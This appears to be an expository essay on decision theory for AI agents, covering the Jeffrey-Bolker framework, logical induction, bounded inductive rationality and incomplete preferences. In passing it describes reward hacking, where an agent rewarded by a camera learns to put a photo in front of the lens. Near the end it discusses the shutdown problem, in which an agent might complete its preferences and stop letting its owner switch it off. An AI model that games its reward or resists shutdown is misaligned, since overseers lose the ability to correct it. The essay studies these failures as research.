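Vanessa Kosoy accepts that agents need to state their goals in high-level terms, but thinks the Jeffrey-Bolker framework is at most a hint of how to do it. A complete theory would specify the language in which the agent forms propositions and how observations change their desirability, and would include a proof that an agent built this way behaves well, but the framework provides none of these. Infra-Bayesian physicalism also offers a way to handle changes of ontology, and it keeps a utility function.

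London and Mohseni have since supplied part of the missing rule for agents that add propositions as they go. Suppose an agent gives an act a probability of 0.4, then notices two ways to carry it out and gives them 0.3 and 0.2. Its other acts have a total probability of 0.6, so the probabilities now add up to 1.1, and the agent divides each of them by 1.1. An act that the agent hasn't thought of yet can start as part of a catch-all proposition, "I do something else". These rules keep the probabilities consistent, but the agent still has to find out which version of the act is better.

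Kosoy's other objection is that desirabilities may be as hard to compute as utilities. In the world where the button goes down when a random program halts, the probability of a press is Chaitin's constant, $\Omega$. Even if the agent knows this rule perfectly, the desirability it is supposed to store is $20\,\Omega-10$, which no program can compute. Watching the world doesn't help. A program can calculate $\Omega_n$, the probability of halting within $n$ steps, and after $n$ days without a press the chance of a later one is

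$$\frac{\Omega-\Omega_n}{1-\Omega_n}$$

so an agent that could compute this updated chance could work backwards to $\Omega$. Demski's table was easy to fill in because he chose convenient probabilities.

The example doesn't refute the claim that some uncomputable utilities have computable expectations, because the table is one such case. In the discussion of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski argues that his framework therefore covers more computable agents than the usual one, though he says he hasn't shown this in detail. Kosoy's example does show that an agent with an uncomputable utility can't count on having computable expectations, even in a world it understands completely.

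Another critic thought the difficulty was artificial. If all that matters is whether the agent ever presses the button, the utility function needs only two inputs, "pressed" and "not pressed", and is easy to compute. Demski replied that the agent never observes either input. It observes only whether it has pressed the button today, so its model has to connect these daily observations to the outcome, which is again an infinite task. The critic was willing to leave this task to the agent's probabilities, but that moves the problem out of the utility function without solving it.

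Kosoy also prefers continuous utilities because they guarantee a best policy. Demski would accept a limit on how much the agent loses through its mistakes. He thinks nothing can objectively determine whether an agent has waited too long, because nobody can reliably tell whether it will wait forever. In his view, the agent is misaligned if the people it serves would look at it and tell it to press the button now. He wants to allow every coherent preference to avoid ruling out some that people actually have. For example, someone might value things in terms of both classical economics and "good energy", and keep working out how the two fit together without ever reaching a final list of things to value. Kosoy sees no reason for a theory of ideal agents to cover this. Kosoy thinks people's preferences change over time, and an AI can learn how they change as it learns any other fact.

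### Expectations that resist cheap exploitation

Demski's preferred version replaces Bolker's conditions with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved yet. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats the probability of a claim as the price of a share that pays \$1 if the claim is true. Traders buy and sell shares at the current prices while a slow process proves theorems one after another. Each trader is a program whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of days.

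A trader exploits the prices if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. It risks 50 cents a day until the proof arrives, and from then on makes a sure profit of 50 cents a day. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader can exploit them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce such prices, and that they become fully consistent probabilities in the limit.

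In place of a utility function, the agent has a quantity with a definite value that it may be unable to work out. If the value lies between 0 and 1, the agent estimates it to precision $k$ from the prices of claims about it:

$$\mathbb{E}_k(X)=\frac1k\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}P\!\left(X>\tfrac{i}{k}\right)$$

Suppose a plan ends with the diamond safe (1), chipped (0.5) or gone (0), with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For $k=4$, the four probabilities in the sum are 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. Their average is 0.65, the same as the ordinary expected value, 0.5 · 1 + 0.3 · 0.5.

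This gives Demski the updating rule that Kosoy asked for, or at least a standard for one. The agent may revise its expectations however it likes, as long as they aren't too easy to exploit. Evidence can be an observation, a proof or someone's judgement about an imaginary case. Traders that spot inconsistencies grow rich and gain influence over the prices, so the agent's expectations come closer to satisfying the averaging rule over time. For example, the agent learns that the probabilities of three exclusive outcomes should add up to 1 long before it can tell which outcome is true.

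The criterion is weak at any particular moment because it applies only to long-run behavior. An agent would still satisfy it if someone set all of the agent's probabilities to zero on day 23. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical, and point out that it doesn't make decisions.

The criterion also doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about whether the agent will ever press the button. Suppose pressing is worth 10, never pressing is worth −10, and waiting today brings a benefit worth 1. If the agent thinks it is 96% likely to press later, waiting is worth 0.96 · 10 − 0.04 · 10 + 1 = 10.2, so it waits. In general, it waits as long as the benefit exceeds 20 times the probability it assigns to never pressing. Demski acknowledges that an agent based on logical induction could put off pressing forever, and counts this as an open alignment problem.

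Experience may not correct the agent, partly because of a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues prove. If the agent's axioms can't disprove a claim, the probability the agent gives that claim converges to a value above zero. An agent that never presses, but can't prove that it never will, therefore always gives some probability to an eventual press, even in the long run. It can disprove a press on each past day and still expect one on some later day. This would violate Bolker's continuity condition, because the value of "no press so far" would never approach the value of "no press ever". Demski drops the corresponding requirement on probabilities, that the chance of an eventual press equal the sum of the chances for each day, because an agent can't enforce it by checking finitely many days.

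### Learning which promises to trust

An agent that uses these expectations to choose actions can make the same mistake as the agent that took five dollars instead of ten. If the agent never takes an action, traders can't easily correct a wrong estimate of what it would bring, because no result arrives to settle the bet. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids this problem by never assigning values to the options the agent turns down.

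The agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, states how much reward it expects, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent counts as rational if it meets two requirements in the long run. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it by choosing the option it recommends, and the rewards from these tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

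Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between five dollars and ten, worth rewards of 0.5 and 1. One hypothesis recommends taking the ten and predicts a reward of 1. This prediction is correct in every test, so the agent can't accumulate evidence against the hypothesis and must expect a reward of 1 in all but finitely many rounds. Since the agent is not allowed to overestimate its rewards on average, it must also earn 1 on average, which requires taking the ten dollars almost every time.

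The same reasoning applies to a problem that an all-knowing agent can't solve. One option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew both rewards would know its own choice, and would then want to make the other one. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns to take the 0.5, because a hypothesis that predicts 0.5 for the first option is always right, and the second option gives 0 whenever the agent takes it.

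To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction among the hypotheses before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises to deliver, up to its current wealth. The winner makes the decision, pays its bid and keeps the reward, so one that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.4. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance, such as $1/(n\,i^2)$ for hypothesis $i$ in round $n$. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so one that has lost its wealth can always build up enough to be tested again, but the total amount handed out per round shrinks towards zero. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and they prove that some excess is unavoidable.

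They also prove that the agent earns at least the average payoff of an option whose results look random to it, such as a bet on remote digits of π. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray. The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the agents can also settle on almost any other outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee alone.

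These guarantees hold only in the limit, and the agent considers only the current reward. It also takes the reward as given, which leaves open the question of what to value. If the vault's camera supplies the reward, PHOTO always pays 1, so a hypothesis that recommends PHOTO and promises 1 is never wrong. The agent then learns to put a picture in front of the lens. The button example is also a problem, because the agent never receives a reward that shows it will never press the button.

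### Rankings with gaps

Bolker's theorem requires a complete ranking. A reply in the discussion of *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, which compares Savage's framework with Jeffrey's, suggests keeping the propositions but weakening this requirement, as the philosopher Richard Bradley has done. Suppose the vault agent cares about the diamond and about not disturbing the staff, but has no way to weigh one against the other. GUARD scores 0.9 for the diamond and 0.4 for the staff, and PHOTO scores 0.5 and 0.8. The agent prefers neither plan, but it isn't indifferent between them. If it were indifferent, raising GUARD's diamond score to 0.91 would make it prefer GUARD, but it still has no preference.

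John Wentworth once argued that agents without a utility function can still be coherent. If an agent's preferences contain no cycles, nobody can lead it through a series of trades that brings it back to where it started but worse off. One can describe such an agent as a committee in which each member has a utility function and can veto any change. A financial market is one example, because each trader may maximize a utility function even though the market as a whole doesn't have one.

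Wentworth later changed sides. *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell, credits a colleague called Nate with the argument that a committee does better by filling the gaps in its ranking. John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both like the new one better. Their utilities for three toppings are:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
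| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John blocks any swap from mushroom to anchovy and David blocks any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they end up with mushroom on 40% of evenings and each of the others on 30%. They could sign a contract under which each sometimes gives up his veto, with probabilities chosen so that anchovy stays at 30%. If the contract moves 10% of evenings from mushroom to anchovy and another 10% from anchovy to pepperoni, mushroom falls to 30% and pepperoni rises to 40%. John's average utility rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and David's from 1.9 to 2.0. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a committee will keep signing such contracts until it acts like a single utility maximizer.

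They present this as a sketch. John and David must agree about which offers are likely, or they may not find terms that suit both. They must also look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they looked ahead while trading, they might accept a pizza they like less to swap it later, and the argument would have to use the value of holding each pizza at each moment.

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* denies that any theorem shows agents must maximize expected utility to avoid choosing something worse than they could have had. Thornley replied to Wentworth and Lorell that their argument covers only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, the veto. An agent could instead accept any swap it doesn't object to, and refuse every option worse than one it has already turned down. Suppose it prefers pepperoni to mushroom. If it gives up pepperoni for anchovy,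 it will then refuse to exchange the anchovy for mushroom. If it holds mushroom and foresees offers of anchovy and then pepperoni, it can accept both. It avoids the loss and collects the gain without a contract, and its preferences are still incomplete. But the agent has to remember what it turned down, and to collect the gain it has to foresee the later offer.

Philosophers disagree about this too. Doody holds in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that agents with incomplete preferences can be exploited simply because of that incompleteness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey and require only that an agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without breaking the other rules. John and David's committee meets this requirement, since it could rank pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third.

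Wentworth's original argument left out uncertainty. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) covers a version of the uncertain case in which lottery prizes depend on the state of the world and there is a worst outcome. If the agent's preferences are coherent and meet a weak continuity condition, a set of expectation functions represents them, and the agent prefers one option to another when every function in the set ranks it higher. The committee model therefore still applies under uncertainty, with each member having its own probabilities and utilities.

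In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley suggests training agents to have incomplete preferences so that they stay useful and still let people switch them off. An agent with no preference between continuing and stopping has no reason to give anything up to prevent its owner from stopping it. But if Wentworth and Lorell are right, such an agent may gain by completing its preferences, and its owner would then lose this protection without having changed anything.
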